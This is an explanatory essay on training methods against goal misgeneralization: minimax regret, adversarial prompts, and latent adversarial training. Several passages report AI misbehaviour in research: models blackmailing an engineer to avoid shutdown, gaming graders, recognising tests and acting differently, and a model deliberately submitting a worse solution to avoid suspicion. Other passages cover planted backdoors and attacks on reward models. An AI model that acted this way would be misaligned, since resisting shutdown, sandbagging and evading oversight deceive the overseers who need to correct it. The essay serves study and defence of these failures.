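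The agents that failed had also trained on varied levels, since CoinRun generates each level with a different layout, obstacles and enemies. Varied levels help training select between two goals only if they vary in the features on which the goals disagree.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

The researchers who moved the coin already knew which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies training methods that could find levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, without researchers having to specify the proxy.

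Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns on level $\theta$ under the intended goal, scaled between 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, here in the stricter sense that a policy can be perfect for the proxy yet fall more than $C$ short of the best possible $V$. After deployment, the share of distinguishing levels rises to $\beta$.

Ordinary training optimizes average reward, and in practice it stops at a policy within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training might stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best reward. Such a policy loses nothing on the ordinary training levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. Like Friedl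 and colleagues' general result, the theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

Regret measures the loss on each level separately:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta).$$

If a policy can see everything relevant about the level it is in, the best policy does as well as possible on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and on any mixture of those levels it meets after deployment. This rules out a policy whose proxy goal causes more than $\varepsilon$ regret on some level, even if that level is rare in training. The guarantee is weaker when the policy lacks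 information. For example, a refund assistant without access to the notices would have some regret however well it was trained.

The table compares two invented assistants. One checks the notices but makes a mistake 1% of the time, and the other follows the manual perfectly. Some questions concern a rule that no document contains, so no assistant can earn anything on them.

| Question about | Share of training | Best possible reward | Regret of the notice-checker | Regret of the manual-follower |
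|---|---|---|---|---|
| A current entry | 99% | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| An outdated entry | 0.5% | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| A rule found nowhere | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manual-follower has a higher average reward than the notice-checker (0.990 compared with 0.985), so ordinary training would slightly favour it. But its worst-case regret is 1, compared with 0.01 for the notice-checker.

The last row of the table shows why the method uses regret rather than the lowest reward. Both assistants earn 0 on questions about a rule found nowhere, so a developer trying to raise the lowest reward could not tell them apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training to raise the lowest reward can also produce the wrong goal when even the best policy does badly on some levels.

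### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Nobody can compute the worst level exactly in a large environment. Methods known as unsupervised environment design approximate it with an adversary, a second procedure that picks training levels on which the current policy seems to have high regret. Prioritized level replay, in the version that the researchers tested, works like this:

1. Draw new levels from the ordinary training distribution, run the policy on them and estimate its regret on each.
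2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
3. At other times, draw levels from the store, train the policy on them and update the estimates. Levels that the policy has mastered gradually lose their places.

ACCEL, a more flexible method, also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used for training, estimates the policy's regret on the edited versions, and stores those with the highest estimates.

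Both methods require a value for the best possible reward on a level. A practical estimate is the highest reward that any attempt at that level has earned so far. The researchers also tried calculating the value exactly, which is feasible for a small maze but not for most real tasks.

They compared these methods with ordinary training in three grid games. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The final tests used only distinguishing levels.

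Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner game and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the corner game, every regret-based method produced the right goal at 1%, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

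Each of the other combinations failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, although in theory, protection should hold however rare those levels are. An adversary that only replays levels cannot store one it has never drawn. ACCEL had the same limitation in the main experiments because its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment with edits that could do this, ACCEL could prevent the wrong goal even when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

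The practical regret estimate caused a more serious failure in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. In the distinguishing levels, chests are scarce and the agent rarely gets a high reward by chance, so the estimate of the best possible reward was too low.

The refund shop could have the same problem. If its assistant has never given the true answer to some outdated question, the highest reward so far and the current reward are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0. The adversary would then discard the question that the assistant most needs to train on. Asking the staff to write one good answer to each question would fix the estimate.

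### Proxies that survive the variation

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they have found them, and that the reward is reliable on those levels. An accurate reward model provides the reliable reward. Whether developers can train on distinguishing levels depends on the range of situations they can generate, and the guarantee covers only that range.

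If the shop generates thousands of outdated entries, each with a notice that states the new rule, an assistant that follows the manual does badly, but one whose goal is "follow the newest document" earns full reward. That second assistant would fail later, when the newest document is a notice meant for another branch. The shop could add such notices to training, but some other proxy would fit the enlarged set. Likewise, in the six-label version of the Alice and Bob experiment, training on three labels selected the sub-policy that answered under exactly those three.

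Successive rounds of training can still be worthwhile, because each one removes a proxy that would have caused errors. Their value depends on whether the remaining proxies differ from the truth in situations customers encounter.

A capable model can also learn to treat the added situations as a separate category. If all the invented notices have a similar style, the assistant might learn to check notices written in that style and continue to trust the manual elsewhere, which would earn full reward.

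Something similar has happened with language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in "honeypots", fictional situations that give a model the chance to do something harmful for the sake of its goal. In one of them, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar invented situations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from those in that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training.

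The original failure also seemed to come from a gap between two categories, chats and agentic tasks. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses to read email or run programs. Kutasov and colleagues think this left the models without guidance in agentic tasks, so that they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AI systems.

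### Does breadth help language models?

One of Anthropic's experiments started with chats in which a user asked for something harmful. The researchers kept the requests the same but added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts more varied and complex. Although the tools were of no use for the requests and a person was still present in every conversation, mixing these versions in with the simple chats made the model improve faster on the honeypots. The gain was small but statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer associated its safety training with conversations that had no tools, though the experiment did not test this.

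In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of computation. One received only standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of the data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These conversations covered fifteen traits and twelve domains, including health, law and education.

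The second model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Statistically significant changes included 30 improvements and three declines. A version trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations, so the benefits extended to subjects that the added data had left out.

But adding data from one domain can also improve results in others, which complicates the case for breadth. When the added 5% came entirely from health conversations, the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. Its score for avoiding reward hacks on programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

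The two averages suggest that a disposition can spread from a single domain, but they come from different sets of evaluations, so they don't show that one domain works better than twelve. The content of the multi-domain conversations may matter more than their range of subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues designed them around conflicting interests, uncertain facts and attempts at manipulation, where neither a pleasant answer nor a blanket refusal would do. These conversations worked much like distinguishing levels, because they penalized habits that pass for good behaviour in easy cases. A cleaner test of breadth would keep the number of conversations fixed and vary only the number of domains.

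### Training on reasons

Several teams have tried to improve generalization by teaching models why an action is right. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 honeypot transcripts in which the model behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour in the test honeypots only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an instruction to think carefully about honesty and human oversight, and removed the instruction before training. These answers discussed ethics more, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

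The same manipulation of prompts, used for the opposite purpose, taught GPT-4o-mini to cheat on programming tests even though the solutions it trained on were honest. In both cases the visible actions were acceptable, and the accompanying reasoning seems to have changed what the model learned.

The best training data was quite unlike the tests. It consisted of chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. The model did as well with 3 million tokens of these chats as with about 85 million tokens of honeypots. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

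*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about goals that fit the same training data. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same examples of these preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

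The cheese examples could not distinguish the two values, so the earlier documents must have. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple model to illustrate how, in reinforcement learning, the strategies a network happens to try early can similarly determine which solution it learns.

Li and colleagues also tested a case more relevant to safety, in which an email agent finds information that its company may replace it. Training on documents about the intended principles before training on example conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With much more conversation data, though, the second model's rate fell close to zero without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce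 the number of examples needed.

Explanations also worked somewhat better than extra rules. Li and colleagues expanded five rules with either reasons or many detailed sub-rules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both generalized better than the bare rules. The rate at which one model twisted its own safety rules to justify harm fell from 20% to 12% with the sub-rules and to 2% with the reasons.

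Developers can also supply the principles when the model answers. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training that teaches a model to reason about whatever principles it is given. On principles held out from training, the trained models' answers won 67% to 87% of paired comparisons against answers from models that were only prompted to reason this way. The refund shop could use such a model and state that a valid notice overrides the manual, but someone would still have to know which principle the assistant needs.

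Most of these experiments on reasons trained models to imitate chosen text and didn't use scores from a reward model. They show that developers have other ways to influence a policy's goal when the rewards don't determine it. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

### Variety and the approval-seeker

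By contrast, an assistant that wants the grader's approval, and correctly predicts an accurate grader, gives the true answer to every question in training, however varied the questions are. The share $\Delta$ of questions on which it differs from a truth-telling assistant stays at zero, so training would take infinitely long to remove its desire for approval. An adversary searching for regret would find none. Højmark and colleagues make this point about reward-seeking generally, and conclude that expanding the training distribution may not remove it.

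Developers could try to create a disagreement by misleading the assistant about its grader. A training prompt might falsely state that the grader rewards the manual's wording, while the reward model continues to reward the truth. An approval-seeker that believed the statement would score 0. But training might just teach it to ignore such statements. Højmark and colleagues similarly worry that correcting a reward-seeker's bad behaviour could change its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting without changing its underlying preference.

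Variety might even encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, explores this possibility with a mathematical toy model. It divides replies into those that reason about the grader and act on that reasoning, with probability $p$, and those that don't. If the first kind earns $s$ on average and the second earns $\ell$, the policy's expected reward is

$$p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell.$$

The difference $s-\ell$ is the skill gap. When it is positive, training makes reasoning about the grader more common. Training also makes the policy better at doing each task directly, which closes the gap. The outcome depends on which happens faster. Variety affects this because the habit of asking what the grader rewards may carry over from one kind of task to all the others, while a trick for one kind of task may be useless elsewhere.

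A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of task, the habit of reasoning about the grader transfers fully between them, and direct skills don't transfer at all. Write $p=\sigma(z)$ and $\ell=\sigma(y)$, and hold $s$ fixed. Gradient ascent then gives

$$\dot z = N\,p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \dot y = (1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell).$$

The factor $N$ appears because every kind of task strengthens the same habit. Let replies that reason about the grader earn 0.8, and let the others start at 0.4. For reasoning about the grader to reach half of all replies before direct skill catches up, $N$ must be at least roughly the following:

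| Share of replies that reason about the grader at the start | Kinds of task needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 73 |
| 0.1% | 714 |

The essay calls this threshold the critical diversity. For small starting shares, a habit that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many kinds of task. The essay also ran simulations in which skills could also improve with reasoning about the grader and tasks could differ from one another. Plotting critical diversity against starting share on logarithmic scales again gave a nearly straight line.

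The essay's result depends on the strong assumptions that every reply is either reward-seeking or not, that transfers between tasks add up linearly, and that learning to do a task directly does nothing for the reward-seeking version of the same skill. The result also usually requires that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage at the start. When the grader makes mistakes, exploiting them can provide that advantage. With an accurate reward model, the advantage would have to come from something else, such as working out what an ambiguous task requires, and it might be small or absent.

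The choice of what to compare reward-seeking with matters even more. The model compares it only with skills that work on one kind of task, but other habits transfer too. A commenter on the essay gave the example of arithmetic, which is widely useful and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Working out what the customer needs and checking what is true are also general habits. If they transfer as well as reasoning about the grader does, variety should favour all of them over memorized tricks.

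Nobody has yet tested the toy model's prediction on a language model. The essay proposes starting with small models trained to reason about the grader at a known rate, on tasks where such reasoning helps. Researchers would run reinforcement learning on one task at a time and then on several together, to check whether the habit can start out rarer and still take over when there are more tasks.

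## Training on adversarial prompts

Adding variety helps only if developers vary the feature on which the goals differ, and they may not know which feature that is. In adversarial training, developers instead search for prompts on which the current policy's replies score badly, train the policy on those prompts, and then search again with the updated policy.

The method also makes fuller use of an accurate reward model by having it score replies to prompts that nobody would otherwise have written, in addition to the prompts that developers collect for ordinary training.

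### One round of search and training

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of prompts that the search can reach. Adversarial training tries to make the policy's largest regret on any of them as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\; \Big[\max_{y}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

The search maximizes over $x$, and training minimizes over $\theta$. This is minimax regret with prompts in place of game levels. Developers approximate it by alternating between search and training.

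Suppose the refund shop generates practice prompts with invented manuals and notices, and a notice overturns the relevant entry in only one prompt out of 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 prompts then has an 18% chance of including such a case. A search might go like this:

1. A second language model, the adversary, alters 200 ordinary practice prompts. It rewords some questions, edits some manuals and adds some notices.
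2. The assistant answers each altered prompt ten times, and the reward model scores the answers. Nearly every prompt averages 1. On three of them, an added notice changes the rule that the customer asks about, and the assistant averages 0.
3. The adversary writes several hundred variations on those three prompts, covering other products and rules, and keeps the ones on which the assistant still fails.
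4. The developers mix these prompts into training. Quoting the old rule earns 0, and the updates strengthen any sampled answer that states the new one. If the assistant never samples such an answer, the shop's staff have to write some.
5. The adversary starts again with the updated assistant. If that assistant now follows whichever notice is newest, the next search may turn up notices meant for another branch.

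In the mixture model with two sub-policies, truth-telling takes about 66,000 units of time to rise from 50% to 90% when one training prompt in 10,000 separates the goals, and 13 units when half of the prompts do. The search for adversarial prompts also adapts to the policy. If an assistant trusted the manual only on warranties, the search would collect questions about warranties, whereas a developer who chose varied prompts in advance would have to cover every product.

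### The reward model on strange prompts

The search flags prompts whose answers score low, whatever the cause. If the reward model wrongly rejects a true answer, the prompt looks like a failure of the policy, and training on it teaches the policy to say something false. Suppose the policy fails on one prompt in 10,000 and the reward model wrongly rejects good answers on a different one in 10,000. The reward model's errors would affect 0.01% of prompts in ordinary training, but half of the prompts that a thorough search flags. If the reward model instead gives a false answer a high score, the search misses a real failure.

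*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, warned that all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attack, including game-playing programs far stronger than any human. It suggested that worst-case performance might keep lagging behind average performance.

Leading reward models have had the same weakness. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to write bad replies that get high scores. When $R_1$ scored a reply above the starting policy's average, the model's reward was $R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$. Here $R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is another reward model. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some highly scored replies had no punctuation,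 and others had random text in the middle.

The researchers then added about 1,000 of these replies to the training data, each paired with an ordinary reply marked as better, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds their attack stopped working. RLHF with the improved reward models could run for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

This is progress, but the attack relies on two reward models disagreeing. If both had learned to reward answers that match the manual, both would score an outdated answer highly and the search would miss it. Bukharin and colleagues also looked for strange replies to ordinary prompts, whereas adversarial training of a policy also needs correct scores on strange prompts. The refund shop can get some of those scores from practice cases, because whoever writes an invented notice knows the new rule.

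### Human adversaries and a story filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested the method at Redwood Research with paid human adversaries. A language model had to continue a short story excerpt with one sentence in which no character was injured, and a classifier filtered its attempts. The adversaries targeted the classifier rather than the language model, trying to write sentences that described an injury but that the classifier would pass as safe.

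The team trained the classifier against three kinds of attack. People wrote the first examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and people then wrote more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The time needed to find a new failure roughly doubled:

| Classifier | Average time without the tool | Average time with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
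| After all three kinds of attack | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training didn't eliminate failures, but those that remained were milder and more often involved implied or indirect injuries. On ordinary test sentences, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious ones both before and after the training, so random testing would have shown no improvement.

### What it means to find no failures

If a policy fails on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance that $N$ random prompts reveal no failure is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

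$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After 3,000 random prompts without a failure, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But that rate is an average over the kind of prompts it sampled. If one prompt in 10,000 is about an overturned entry, an assistant that gets every one of them wrong has a failure rate of 0.01%, which is within the bound. After launch, when customers ask about such entries 5% of the time, the same assistant fails 5% of the time.

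Even without such a shift, a low failure rate may not be low enough. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers the chance of at least one failure during deployment, treating all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. After $N$ tests without a failure, the chance of at least one in $m$ further uses is

$$\frac{m}{N+m+1}.$$

This is about 50% with 3,000 tests and 3,000 customers, and 99.7% with the same number of tests and a million customers. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a policy that developers have reason to trust, but the calculation shows why they need something better than random tests for rare, serious failures.

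An adversarial search can do better because it concentrates on likely failures. How much its silence proves depends on how good it is. Let $s$ be the probability that the search finds a failure if one exists, and suppose the shop starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance of one. If the search finds nothing, that chance becomes

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

It falls to 9% when $s$ is 90%, but only to 47% when $s$ is 10%. If Ziegler and colleagues' search times followed an exponential distribution, an hour's search of their final classifier would find no failures 10% of the time with the tool and 26% of the time without it, although failures certainly existed.

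Developers can estimate $s$ by planting failures in a policy and counting how many the search finds. The estimate may be too high, because planted failures could be easier to find than ones that arose in training.

### Describing a prompt instead of writing it

For some failures, $s$ is practically zero. Hubinger repeats an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can recognise such a prompt with one multiplication, but the adversary can't write one without first finding the factors. If somebody publishes the factors one day, the model could encounter such a prompt in use.

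Christiano's 2019 writing on worst-case guarantees set a deliberately modest standard for this problem. Training should produce a policy that earns high reward on average and always behaves "acceptably". Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable. Requiring acceptable behaviour should not make the task much harder.

His solution to the factoring example was to relax the adversary's job. Instead of a complete prompt, the adversary supplies a description of one, such as "the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger's version weights each description $\alpha$ by how likely it is to come true after deployment:

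$$P(\alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha).$$

For the refund assistant, $\alpha$ might be "a notice has overturned the entry that the customer asks about". If this will be true of 5% of questions, and the assistant will mislead the customer in 99% of those cases, the product of the two probabilities is about 5%. This estimate doesn't require guessing which rule will change or how the notice will be worded.

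The difficulty is estimating the second probability, because developers can't run the policy on a description. An overseer would have to work out from the network's internals what the policy would do. Hubinger proposed that a strengthened version of the model, with people involved at first, could do this using tools for inspecting networks. He acknowledged that the plan depends on how well those tools work on a model that is trying to deceive the overseer.

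### Attacking internal states

A more practical relaxation lets the adversary change the network's internal activity directly. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, wrote about this idea, and a commenter welcomed it because the lack of a practical way to implement relaxed adversarial training had seemed a roadblock. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, put it in this form:

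$$\min_\theta \sum_i\; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big).$$

The early layers $f_\theta$ turn the prompt $x_i$ into internal activity, and the later layers $g_\theta$ turn that activity into a reply. The adversary adds a disturbance $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, to the internal activity to make the desired reply $y_i$ as unlikely as possible. Training then adjusts the network to give the desired reply despite the disturbance. In ordinary adversarial training, the disturbance is added to the input.

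Some of the resulting states correspond to no possible prompt, so part of the effort may be wasted. Others may correspond to prompts that the adversary could never have written, which is why the relaxation is used. The relaxation also makes the adversary's work easier, because gradients can adjust internal activity smoothly, while words can only be swapped.

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors, which are responses that a particular trigger sets off, and then trained the models on clean data. The results depended on the task:

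- In image classification, latent attacks did much better than attacks on the input. On a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and robustness, the improvement was 68% greater for unfamiliar attacks. It was also 68% greater for backdoors with a patch as the trigger, but only 1.5% greater for backdoors with a natural feature as the trigger.
- In classifying text, the advantage was about 1%.
- In generating text with Llama-2-7B-chat, latent attacks removed backdoors better with one dataset and worse with another. In some configurations, either method made a backdoor more entrenched.

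They also found latent training less predictable, and sensitive to which layer they disturbed.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the adversary push the network towards a specific kind of bad reply. They used this method to remove backdoors from five language models without knowing the triggers, though they knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like. In one model, the average safety score with the trigger present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with DPO alone, and to 2.7 with latent attacks added. In another, DPO alone raised the score only from −4.6 to −4.3, while adding latent attacks raised it to 0.

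The same team compared latent attacks with R2D2, an automated method that searches for text that brings out harmful replies when added to a prompt. On Llama-2-7B-chat, training that included latent attacks matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of one common attack fell from 49% to 7%, compared with 14% for ordinary refusal training. The researchers could still get past the defences by hand, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

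In 2026, researchers tried to reduce the computation that latent training needs and its dependence on examples of harm. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) avoids updating all the model's weights and plans its attacks on a smaller stand-in model that keeps the most important neurons. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains on 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions a harm, whereas earlier methods used hundreds or thousands of harmful examples. The adversary pushes the model towards answers that don't fit the intended trait, and training teaches the model to give answers that fit anyway. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies a targeted version of the same idea.

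These methods are promising for the refund problem because nobody has to foresee the failing prompt. However, researchers built and tested them mainly to stop harmful replies. Developers know what a harmful reply looks like, but they would not know which behaviour to target if nobody had noticed the proxy goal.

### Policies that recognise a test

Training on adversarial prompts can remove the failures those prompts expose without changing the goal that caused them. The assistant might learn to check the notices only when a prompt looks like a test, as could also happen with invented notices written in a recognisable style. It would still earn full reward on every adversarial prompt.

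The best-known evidence for this worry is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of models with planted backdoors. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, it found that adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. In their own experiments, DPO alone, which is not adversarial, also left one backdoor more firmly embedded.

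Later evidence comes from models without a planted trigger. GPT-5.5 and other models recognised Højmark and colleagues' prompts about conflicting coding styles as a test, and GPT-5.5 sided with the users. As preliminary support, Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which greater awareness of the graders went together with clearly poorer generalization from alignment training. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, a model that had gained unauthorized access to the right answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

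Sheshadri and colleagues show that adversarial training can do more than hide a backdoor, at least in small models. They present their results as a solution to the sleeper agent problem, but that seems too strong. Their triggers were fixed keywords, whereas a capable model that recognises tests could rely on many clues at once.

A policy can also gain only so much by recognising tests. An adversary that searches for the policy's failures will look for prompts that the policy takes to be real. If each round makes the policy more suspicious, it will treat more real prompts as tests and behave well on those too. The policy could still misbehave under conditions that it can check but the adversary cannot fake, as in the factoring example. Hubinger suggests that the date could work similarly. An adversary can put a later date in a prompt, but it can't supply a year of real events to match.

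Developers can respond by making adversarial prompts more realistic. The refund shop could build them from real conversations, then test whether the assistant or a separate classifier can tell them apart from ordinary customer questions. If neither does better than chance, the assistant probably has little basis for distinguishing them. The test can't detect clues that will appear only after launch.

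Latent attacks are another possible response. They could push the network towards the state it would be in if it believed that nobody was grading, without needing a prompt that convinces it of this. But the disturbance has to reach that state, and Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret the size of a disturbance or to choose the size on principle.

Developers can also look for signs that the model recognises a test and give less weight to good behaviour that comes with them. Reading the model's written reasoning will miss some cases. In Højmark and colleagues' targeted tests, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without written reasoning about the grader. Monitoring the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8, could catch some of these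 cases.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more ambitious plan that would avoid test prompts altogether. It wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe by analysing the network, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. In principle, such an estimate could cover failures too rare for random sampling to find, and the policy would have no prompt to recognise as a test. But a policy trained to lower the estimate might learn to exploit errors in it, so ARC wants an estimator that is robust to adversaries. ARC says the plan depends on several ingredients working as hoped.
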